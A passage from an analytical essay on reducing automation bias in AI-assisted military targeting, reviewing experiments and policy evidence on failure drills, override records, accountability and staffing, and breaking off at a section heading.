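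The surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 for the civilians and 2025 for the cadets, and AI tools became far more common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge had not changed enough to matter, but the comparison group is young people with a university education, who are probably among the quickest to take up such tools. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one American academy.

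In the adjusted analysis, AI background did not predict errors, which weakens the simple explanation that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. The result doesn't rule out an effect of the academy's teaching, because the index of AI background measures things like programming experience and hearing about AI from friends, and all the cadets shared whatever West Point taught them.

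The curve from the earlier experiment doesn't explain the result either. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets had moved further along it, towards well-calibrated trust. But by the earlier equation, switching peaks at a score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41. The two studies weight the index slightly differently, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, people near the peak should have switched more than the civilians, and the cadets switched less.

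Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Someone who is sure of the answer has little reason to defer, and in the larger experiment people with better practice scores switched less. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for those scores, so skill probably doesn't fully explain it. The effect of skill still matters for targeting, because a commander reading a casualty forecast usually can't tell from the file alone whether it is right.

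The task had a correct answer that participants could find by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. They did not have to decide whether destroying an aircraft was worth a number of civilian lives. At most, the experiment is relevant to how an officer might treat a target identification or a casualty forecast before judging proportionality.

### Practice with a system that fails

Experiments on failure drills give firmer evidence, because researchers randomly chose which participants would see the system fail. In several of these experiments, participants monitored a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised the alarm, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. They could check each diagnosis against the underlying readings, such as tank levels and gas flows, much as an officer could open the sources behind a forecast.

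In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to find faults by hand before giving them an automated diagnostic aid. They told every participant that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to check its diagnosis. The aid gave half of the participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end.

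Nine of the 44 participants who had not seen the aid fail (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Both groups had received the warning, but seeing one failure had a much greater effect. Participants who had seen an early failure also checked more of the relevant readings over the following two hours (97.4% against 92.0%), although their trust in the aid gradually recovered.

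Five of the eleven people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Most of these five seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in. A commander could similarly open the aid agency's message, glance at it and approve the strike. In a drill, trainers should therefore ask officers what they found in the file as well as whether they opened it.

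The protection also seems narrow. In a small experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students and later excluded one (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008). Half practised with an aid that gave no alarm for two of ten faults. The others practised with an aid that made no errors, but were told it might fail.

During the test, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

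| | Practised with missed alarms | Only told of possible failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Participants who practised with missed alarms learned to watch for faults when the aid gave no alarm, but they did not become more doubtful of its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid reported no faults.

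For targeting, this suggests that a drill with an outdated population table might not prepare anyone for a hidden fuel store, because the table produces a wrong number, which resembles a wrong diagnosis, while the fuel produces no warning, which resembles a missed alarm. An army would have to plant both kinds of error, along with correct forecasts that officers might be tempted to dismiss. If every forecast were wrong, officers would learn to ignore the system. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

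The table also shows how quickly people learn from a failure in use. Participants without the drill overlooked the first missed fault 80% of the time but did almost as well as the others on the second. But in a real headquarters, the first failure might lead to a strike on a building full of families. The staff may not find out, because nobody automatically tells them how many people died. The argument for a drill is that staff can make that first mistake in an exercise, where an instructor shows them the result.

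These results seem to conflict with the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The disagreement is partly about the word "prevent". In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, experiencing an earlier failure reduced errors but did not eliminate them, as two people still followed the wrong diagnosis. The experiments were also short and tested engineering students in a laboratory. A drill could have a large effect the same afternoon but none after six months of accurate forecasts.

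### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent trial, run between June and August 2025, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

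Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Because only half of the recommendations were flawed, these averages probably understate the effect of a single error. If the second group did as well as the first on the three patients with sound advice, it scored only about 62% on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that use of the model was optional and that about 70% of participants consulted it.

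The trial shows that doctors can take a fairly long course on evaluating AI and still be misled. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have scored 73% with the flawed advice, or 60%. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take it and others to wait, then give both groups the same flawed recommendations.

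In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed patients with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on assessments by three other language models. These doctors scored significantly higher than the others. A general course may therefore work better when combined with a warning about the particular case on the screen.

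A targeting system could have a similar traffic light, but it would show green for the forecast of six if the other models relied on the same population table. The light would be more useful if it responded to the age of the table or to an unread report about the building.

Teachers can also combine explanation with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then did an exercise with a chatbot. An army could easily copy this format by teaching the system's known failures for an hour, then having trainees spend an afternoon reviewing strike files with planted errors.

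### Learning to weigh from past cases

All these experiments concern questions with correct answers, unlike the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. Comparison with past cases is supposed to improve that weighing, which makes it the most relevant kind of training for the proportionality judgement, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

Two strikes with the same expected number of deaths can differ greatly in what they achieve, and a commander who has studied both is less likely to assume that a forecast below ten deaths makes a strike acceptable. Studying cases can also correct beliefs about forecasts. An officer who has studied the 2017 Mosul strike has reason to ask what a forecast of zero deaths is based on.

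But if instructors choose only strikes that their own army judged lawful, commanders will learn to treat that army's past tolerance for civilian deaths as the standard. It would help to include strikes that commanders called off and cases on which experienced lawyers disagreed. Commanders can also go wrong by comparing cases on the wrong feature. The apartment block may remind a commander of a famous successful strike because both targets were communications centres, even though the earlier one stood in an empty industrial estate.

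Researchers could test this training without deciding how many deaths are too many. They could use the measures from *Unreliable Protection*, such as how closely officers' answers agree and whether irrelevant details shift them. Half of the officers would study past cases before answering, and the other half would study something else. If irrelevant details stopped shifting the trained officers' answers, that would be a clear improvement. Closer agreement would not prove that their judgement had improved, since they might all have absorbed the same instructor's opinion.

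### What armed forces teach now

West Point is the best-documented example of current military teaching on AI. Kahn and colleagues quote the academy's description of a "structured, progressive pathway from foundational concepts to applied expertise". All cadets, including those studying English or politics, learn about using AI tools responsibly. The academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield".

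West Point's training is mainly general AI education, with some practice in using the tools. Kahn and colleagues do not describe drills in which a targeting system fails, or exercises in judging proportionality with an AI forecast. West Point also teaches people at the start of their careers. A general who approves strikes today may have graduated thirty years ago and would need a separate course.

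The US already certifies targeting staff in collateral damage estimation, and it could add a module on the failures of the current decision-support system. The module would reach the analysts who prepare the forecast, but the commander and the legal adviser also need to know the forecast's limits.

Everyday practice can also override formal teaching. CSET compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. Any of these can build automation bias into the way people work. Two Patriot accidents in 2003 killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the system's tracking and identification, and partly to operators' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An officer who has learned to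 question a forecast will soon stop if superiors treat every question as a delay.

### Hours, turnover and software updates

Most of the resources for this training go into building realistic files and keeping an instructor who knows the system, and course time is probably not the main obstacle. The Pakistani doctors' course took 20 hours. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a US targeting team of twenty people using the Maven system matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Giving twenty people a 20-hour course takes 400 working hours, about ten weeks of one person's time. Failure drills need not add much, since Bahner and colleagues let the aid miss two of the ten faults that participants were practising on anyway.

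The drill has to be repeated regularly because staff change posts. If officers stay in a post for two years, about half of the team is new each year, and an annual course would leave some of them working for months without training. An army could require the drill before giving anyone access to the system, but this is harder in a sudden war, when a headquarters may double in size within weeks and the experienced staff have no time to teach.

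Training about a system's typical mistakes can go out of date when the software changes. The first trial with doctors used ChatGPT-4o and the later one ChatGPT-5.1, so advice about the older model's mistakes might already have been out of date by the second trial. Suppose an update to a targeting system similarly replaces the old population table with recent phone data. A commander who remembers that the system undercounts displaced families may now raise a correct forecast from fifteen to thirty. The new version may also miss people who don't carry phones, such as young children, and nobody has warned the commander.

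A short notice with each update would help, listing what has changed, which known failures remain and which new ones testers have found. After a significant change, staff would need a new drill before using the system on real targets. This is feasible if the army controls when updates arrive and has time to test them. If the supplier changes the model every few weeks, the training will always describe an earlier version.

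Secrecy limits what a course can teach. An enemy who knew that a system overlooked people in basements could exploit the weakness, so armies have good reason to classify error rates. Commanders and analysts usually have the clearance to see these rates, but allied officers in the same headquarters may not. Instructors could give those officers practical advice, such as "check the resident count against a second source", without revealing how often the count is wrong.

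The greater difficulty may often be that nobody knows the error rate. To calculate it, an army has to investigate strikes afterwards and compare the forecast deaths with the actual deaths. A supplier's average error rate from tests in one country may be useless in another. Cadets responded sensibly when the researchers told them how well tested an adviser was, but officers can only respond this way if someone has tested the system under similar conditions and tells them the result.

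People need separate practice at working without an aid to keep that skill. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using a highly automated aid, although the colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill experienced doctors lose.

An army could have each analyst work through one file a week without the system's forecast, using drone footage and reports to estimate how many people are in the building. Comparing the estimate with the forecast would give the analyst practice and might expose errors in the software. Calculating blast effects by hand would be less worthwhile, unless the headquarters expects to do so when its network fails. For a team that handles thirty files a night, one unaided file per analyst each week is a small burden, but the exercise would be easy to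 drop when the fighting intensifies.

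## Recording overridden recommendations

A required qualitative review produces written reasons for strikes that go ahead, but if the commander refuses to strike the apartment block, the decision may leave only a closed file. An override record would fill this gap by storing the system's recommendation, the person's decision and the reasons for departing from the recommendation.

### What belongs in the record

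Software can automatically log when a forecast appeared, which version of the model produced it, who opened the file and which button they pressed. An investigator could learn from such a log that a commander rejected a strike at 23:40 after having the file open for four minutes, but not that the reason was a report about displaced families.

An army also needs to know how many recommendations its staff accept, because fifty overrides would be a lot out of sixty recommendations but very few out of six thousand. A record of acceptances doesn't explain why staff made each decision. Written reasons for every strike do, but they leave out the recommendations staff rejected, and staff may have spotted many of the system's errors in those.

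Recording overrides requires a definition of what counts as one. Refusing a recommended strike clearly counts. Delaying it until nearby families leave, or using a smaller bomb, should count too, because the commander has changed what the system proposed. Some systems offer only a forecast, so there is no recommendation to override. An army using one could instead record every case in which a commander replaces the forecast, for instance by changing six predicted deaths to fifteen, even if the strike goes ahead.

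Overrides that stop strikes need to be counted separately from overrides that launch them. Suppose two headquarters each override 50 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 5%. At the first, 45 of the overrides stop a strike that the system recommended, while at the second, 45 launch a strike that the system advised against. Civilians would have much more to fear from the second headquarters, unless its system often overestimates deaths.

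A record for the apartment block might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Strike the top floor with one guided bomb at 02:00; six expected civilian deaths |
| Data behind it | Software version; date of the night-time population table |
| Decision | Strike refused at 23:40 |
| Direction | Towards restraint |
| Disputed facts | About 60 people in the affected area, not 24 (aid agency's report); one in five chance of stored fuel |
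| Disputed weighing | Fifteen deaths, or about forty if fuel burns, are too many for a disruption that our plans make no use of |
| Alternatives | Jam the transmitter; watch the entrance for an evening |
| People | The commander; the analyst and legal adviser; any disagreement between them |
| Time of writing | 23:55; later corrections go below this entry and do not replace it |
| To check later | Number of residents; whether there was fuel; what the enemy units did in the next two days |

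The time of writing matters because the commander may remember the reasons differently after learning the consequences. The record also separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about how to weigh them, because engineers should use the two differently. If the aid agency was right about the 60 people, the population table is wrong and somebody should replace it. But the commander's view that fifteen deaths are too many doesn't reveal a fault in the software. If engineers retrained the system on such views, it would gradually learn one commander's tolerance for civilian deaths and apply it to everyone's files.

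### Investigators, engineers and supervisors

The record is useful to an investigator mainly because it shows what information the headquarters had. Suppose a different commander takes over a week later and approves the same recommendation. The earlier record would prove that the aid agency's report had reached the headquarters, so the new commander's staff should have found it.

Records should also cover warnings that people set aside. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) discusses the strike on an elementary school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran and cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. If the reporting is right, investigators will need to know who saw the warnings and why they went ahead anyway.

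Engineers can look for patterns across many records. One override that mentions displaced families might rest on a commander's hunch, but if 12 of 40 overrides in the same district mention them, that district's population table probably needs replacing.

Supervisors can use the records and the number of acceptances to find reviewers who never disagree. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The guidance treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgement.

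A high rate of agreement with the system is a reason to check how carefully officers review its recommendations, but it does not show that they are careless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An officer who overrides exactly those 50 and an officer who overrides 50 at random both agree with the system 95% of the time, but the second would catch only two or three of the errors on average and would reject 47 or 48 good recommendations.

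To interpret a record of overrides, a supervisor has to know which recommendations were wrong. Airport security uses a method called Threat Image Projection, which the European Union guidance also describes. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. An army could similarly plant false target files among real ones, but it would need a reliable way to stop them before anyone sent an aircraft.

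### When agreeing becomes the easier course

If only overrides need written reasons, officers can save themselves work by agreeing with the system.

Suppose an officer loses 100 points for accepting a wrong recommendation and 5 points for overriding any recommendation, because overriding causes delay and arguments. The points represent everything the officer cares about, including civilian lives, promotion and rest. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, accepting it loses the officer 100*p* points on average. The officer therefore overrides when 100*p* is greater than 5, that is, when the officer thinks the chance of error exceeds 5%. If the army requires a form for each override, and this adds another 5 points to the penalty, the threshold rises to 10%.

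If an officer accurately suspects a 7% chance of error in each of 100 files, seven of the recommendations are wrong. The officer would override all 100 and catch those seven if no form were required, but with the form, the officer accepts all 100, including the seven that are wrong.

The table compares several rules. The last column assumes that 50 of every 1,000 decisions are overrides.

| Who must write reasons | Cost of accepting | Cost of overriding | Officer overrides above | Records per 1,000 files |
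|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100*p* | 5 | 5% | 0 |
| Everyone who overrides | 100*p* | 10 | 10% | 50 |
| Everyone | 100*p* + 5 | 10 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Everyone who overrides, and one in five who accept | 100*p* + 1 | 10 | 9% | 240 |
| A random one in five, whatever they decide | 100*p* + 1 | 6 | 5% | 200 |

Requiring reasons for every decision removes the incentive to agree, but it produces twenty times as many records as requiring them only for overrides, and many would probably contain stock phrases. Requiring reasons for only a sample of acceptances, with the same burden per record, lowers the threshold only from 10% to 9%, because an officer who accepts a recommendation will usually not have to fill in the form.

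Sampling works better if the officers picked have to do more. If one in five officers who accept must explain the decision to a superior in person, a burden of 25 points, then accepting carries an extra burden of 5 points on average and the threshold returns to 5%. Sampling all files at the same rate also restores the threshold, but then only about ten of the fifty overrides would come with reasons, and engineers would lose most of what they could learn from the overrides.

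Sampling has other limits, according to the European Union guidance. Reviewers examine a sample after the decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened, and errors in the remaining cases may go unnoticed. The guidance recommends sampling more often where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. In targeting, this could mean reviewing most strikes on occupied buildings and few on isolated radars.

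The incentive also depends on what else the army requires. If commanders must already write reasons for every strike as part of a qualitative review, a short override record for refusals would make approving and refusing a recommended strike roughly equal work. If refusals needed no explanation, a tired commander could avoid the review by refusing.

A demanding override form would make commanders think harder before attacking against the system's advice. An army could therefore require a full page from a commander who attacks against advice, but only two lines from one who declines a recommended strike. However, if the system wrongly advises against striking a rocket launcher, the extra page could delay a lawful attack that would have saved lives.

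### Being answerable in experiments

Accountability might counteract the incentive to agree. Much of the evidence comes from simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate.

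The aid gave wrong advice six times, and the instruments contradicted it each time. The students with the aid followed this advice 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid gave more correct responses, about 89 compared with 84.

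In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

This result supports making reviewers accountable, but it does not support requiring records only for overrides. The students were accountable for being right, whether they followed the aid or rejected it. A commander who has to give reasons only for overrides is accountable for disagreeing, which creates a different incentive.

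Results from trained professionals are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on some of them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also associates a feeling of accountability with more checking. But the researchers found this pattern after the experiment, and careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Pilots also answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter's instructions may add little, and the same could be true of commanders.

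The experiment closest to targeting is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. This result is encouraging because a commander also needs to notice when a system is doing badly, but the sample was small for four conditions.

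The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, *Check the box!*, is only indirect evidence against this safeguard. Stressing people's responsibility did not make them check an AI's advice more thoroughly. However, the researchers distinguish responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. An override record imposes accountability, which the experiment did not test.

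### What doctors write when they disagree

Hospitals have asked for override reasons on a far larger scale than any army is likely to. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the software displays an alert, and the doctor can either cancel the order or override the alert and give a reason.

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle et al., 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The software required a reason for overriding critical alerts, but 53% of the entries contained none. Only 20% of the reasons for overriding critical alerts were clinically useful to the people checking the order. The most common clinical justifications were that the patient was already taking the combination or that somebody was monitoring the patient.

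A compulsory text box may not produce an explanation. Doctors see many alerts a day, some of them irrelevant, and soon learn how little they can type to override one. A commander with thirty strike files might do the same.

Override data can still be useful if somebody checks them against the facts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) analysed 157,483 alerts, of which doctors had overridden 52.6%. Reviewers examined a sample of the overrides and judged 92% of those for allergy alerts appropriate, but only 12% of those for alerts about patients' kidney function. A hospital could respond by removing many of the allergy alerts and finding out why doctors ignored the kidney alerts. The override rate alone would not have revealed this difference, since doctors overrode more than three-quarters of both kinds.

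Written reasons changed decisions much more in a trial of antibiotic prescribing, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (JAMA, 2016). Meeker, Linder and colleagues randomly assigned 47 American practices with 248 clinicians to different combinations of three measures for 18 months. All three aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar illnesses that antibiotics do not help.

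The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes how the written justification worked. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a typed reason, with no ready-made options. The alert warned that colleagues would see the reason in the patient's medical record. If the clinician left it blank, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Cancelling the order required no explanation.

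| | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Control practices | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |

Prescribing fell in both groups, perhaps partly because clinicians knew researchers were watching, but it fell by seven percentage points more with written justification (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). A follow-up by Linder and colleagues, published in 2017, tracked prescribing for a year after the prompts were switched off. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had used written justification but kept falling in the control practices.

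The trial is good evidence that professionals act differently when they have to write a reason that colleagues can read. But it also shows that this requirement can create a strong incentive to agree. The clinicians had to write a reason only if they departed from the guideline, so they departed from it less. This was good for patients because the guideline was right. If the same prompt appeared whenever a commander rejected a recommended strike, commanders would probably reject fewer strikes and so approve some on buildings full of displaced families.

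The alert in the trial depended on the diagnosis the clinician entered, so a clinician could avoid it by entering a different one. A commander who doesn't want to explain a refusal could similarly avoid doing so by sending the file back for "more information" until the target has moved. A supervisor would have to count these returned files along with the overrides.

### Kentucky's bail judges

In Kentucky, a law made judges give a reason for departing from a default on bail. After an arrest, a court officer telephones a judge, who decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. A checklist rates each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges who disagreed could give a reason of just a few words, such as "flight risk".

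In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases to measure the effect of the recommendation itself. Judges could ask for the risk level before the law took effect, so many of them learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If judges used it only as information, their decisions should hardly have changed. Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which had no recommendation, and looked closely at cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

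Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. This may be partly because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which they had apparently done in only about 80% of cases before. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary.

Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame because they can point to it if a released defendant commits another crime. The findings fit this explanation but do not rule out others. Some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's decision.

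If the explanation is right, the incentive problem is worse. Suppose an officer who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the system, and so loses 50 points instead of 100 for missing an error. If only overrides require a form, the officer would override when 50*p* is greater than 10, that is, when the suspected chance of error is above 20%. A commander who refuses a recommended strike also signs a record of the refusal, and can easily be identified and questioned about it if the enemy unit shells a village the next day.

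Yet the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default.

These results are compatible. Before the law, judges granted release without money bail in only 32% of all cases, whereas the new recommendation covered 90%. Judges could therefore become much more lenient and still override the recommendation most of the time.

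Kentucky's experience is therefore some evidence that asking for reasons need not suppress disagreement. But its requirement was so light that the reasons probably revealed little. The antibiotic prompt took more effort to answer and exposed clinicians to scrutiny from colleagues, and it changed behaviour much more. An army that wants informative records of overrides may have to accept some added pressure on people to agree with the system, or put similar pressure on those who accept its recommendations.

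The state's data also show why recording every decision is useful. In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black than for white defendants with the same risk score. A researcher can find such a pattern only by comparing overrides with acceptances in similar cases, because no individual judge's reason, such as "flight risk", would have revealed it. An army could make the same comparison between districts to see whether its commanders hold back less often in some than in others when the expected harm is similar.

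### Measuring the same harm before and after

An override record shows that a commander disagreed with the system, but only the outcome can show whether the commander was right about the facts. If commanders raised the forecast of civilian casualties in 40 cases and later counts support them in 30, the system is underestimating casualties. If the counts support them in only five, the commanders are probably dismissing good forecasts.

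Dorsey wants armed forces to measure the same kinds of civilian harm before and after an attack. At present the two measurements may not be comparable. A forecast may give a number of deaths, while the assessment afterwards consists of satellite images showing that a building has lost its roof.

For the apartment block, a usable comparison would begin with a forecast listing deaths, injuries, people made homeless and damage to services such as water. After a strike, analysts would fill in the same list for the same area and period. If the forecast covered one day but people died of burns a week later, analysts would have to count those deaths separately or extend the forecast.

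Imagery alone cannot provide these numbers. Dorsey suggests drawing on community impact reports and partnerships with non-governmental organisations, so that civilians' experience informs later estimates. Hospital lists and calls to local aid workers would also help, although each source has gaps, and a party to the conflict may inflate or conceal deaths. The work also needs investigators, and the US has been reducing their number.

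Even a careful comparison of forecasts with outcomes can mislead, because armies see outcomes only for the strikes they carry out. For example, a commander might consider two strikes that would each kill ten civilians. The system forecasts six deaths from the first and fourteen from the second, so its errors cancel out. The commander approves the first strike and refuses the second. Ten civilians die, and analysts conclude that the system underestimates deaths by four, because they never learn about the overestimate. If engineers raised all forecasts to compensate, the forecasts would be too high on average.

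### Strikes that never happened

If the commander decides not to strike the apartment block, there are no casualties to count, so no one will ever know whether the strike would have killed six, fifteen or forty people.

Bail decisions have the same problem in reverse. As Albright notes, nobody can check whether detaining a defendant was right, because a jailed defendant cannot skip court or commit another crime outside. The mistakes people can see are therefore lenient ones, which gives judges a reason to be harsh.

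Commanders may have an incentive to attack because a mistaken refusal is usually more visible than a mistaken approval. If they refuse a strike and the enemy unit kills soldiers the next day, their own side will hear about it immediately. If they approve a strike and more civilians die than expected, the deaths may remain unknown unless somebody investigates. Override records could make this worse, because they would link a named commander to each refusal that seems to have gone wrong, while refusals that saved lives would have no visible outcome.

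Analysts can still check many of the facts behind a refusal. Drone footage over the next few evenings could show how many people live in the block. If the army later captures the district, it could search the basement for fuel. Intercepted messages might show whether the communications centre directed any attacks during the two days in question. If 60 people lived there, the commander was right about the number, and engineers can correct the table even though nobody died.

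Comparing similar files that reached different officers would also help. If a headquarters assigned files to duty officers at random, its analysts could check whether more enemy attacks followed the decisions of officers who refused more strikes, without anyone having to order a strike for the sake of research.

### Fear of the record

An honest override record can become evidence against the person who wrote it. Suppose a commander rejects the system's advice and attacks, writing that its forecast of twenty deaths is too high, and turns out to be wrong. A prosecutor would start with that written explanation. Other officers would learn from the case to write as little as possible, or to follow the system.

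Devitt (2022) argues that after an incident society is likely to punish the human operators, while the people who created and maintain the decision system face little accountability. The paper also warns that information systems can push operators into complying with an algorithm's assessment, which makes it unfair to treat the operators as free agents afterwards. Devitt proposes mapping who was responsible by adding questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, an interview technique for reconstructing how someone made a difficult decision.

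An override record could include some of this, such as which office maintains the population table and when that office last updated it, so that investigators can look beyond the commander. Devitt's interviews would take longer than filling in a form, but an army could hold them for a few serious cases.

Another option is to protect people who report honest mistakes. Aviation authorities do this for many safety reports, because pilots who fear punishment keep quiet. An army could promise not to use override records in promotion decisions or minor disciplinary cases. It could not promise this for war crimes, which states have a duty to investigate and prosecute. Some fear would therefore remain, probably greatest in the cases where the record is most important.

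Records can also protect the officers who write them. An officer who wrote at 23:55 that the building held 60 people can prove they raised this if someone else later orders the strike. Another reason to record acceptances is that officers who accept recommendations would have similar protection if they wrote down what they checked.

### Secrecy and storage

A good override record contains information an enemy could use, such as which informants the staff trust, where their drones can see and in which buildings the system miscounts people, so armies will classify most of these records. Just Security observes that classification makes it harder to investigate AI-supported decisions and to explain them to the civilians affected. It also notes that the record-keeping clauses in recent US bills give little guidance on what armed forces would have to keep.

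Inspectors with security clearance could read the full records, provided they worked outside the chain of command that wrote them. The army could publish yearly totals of overrides in each direction and the share that somebody followed up. These totals would reveal little to an enemy, but outsiders could not tell from a low override rate whether the system was accurate or the staff had stopped checking it.

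Written records take up almost no space. A headquarters that handles thirty files a night handles 10,950 a year, which at five kilobytes each would come to about 55 megabytes. Six hours of video per file, at two gigabytes an hour, would come to about 131 terabytes a year, which is feasible in a data centre but awkward for a headquarters with damaged network links. An army could keep only the footage for strikes on occupied buildings and for overrides, plus a random sample of the rest.

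Old versions of the data are easily lost. If engineers replace the population table in March, an investigator in June cannot reconstruct why the system forecast six deaths in February unless somebody saved the February table and the software that used it. The army should also immediately send a copy of each record to an office outside the headquarters, so that nobody at the headquarters can rewrite the reasons after learning how many people died.

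## Whether there is time and staff for these safeguards

Reviews, drills and override records take staff time, and AI-supported campaigns move so fast that some critics doubt there is any to spare. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled targeting under human control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Whether an army has the time and staff for the safeguards depends largely on how many people it has for each target and how long before the strike it knew about the target.

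### The pace of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets. Just Security describes this as ten times as many targets as the US could process before it had Maven.

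In June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave another figure in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer credited xAI's chatbot Grok with contributing to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about 500 targets a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, a lower average of about 340 a day.

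None of these figures measures how long anyone spent on a file. A target hit on the first day may have been on a list for years. A July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the opening strikes.

The number of people involved has fallen sharply. Kahn and colleagues compare a 20-person team from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps with the cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift and only reviewed files, they would have 240 hours a day, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, presumably had far more than 20 people working on Iran, so the actual time per target was probably longer.

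### The staffing sum

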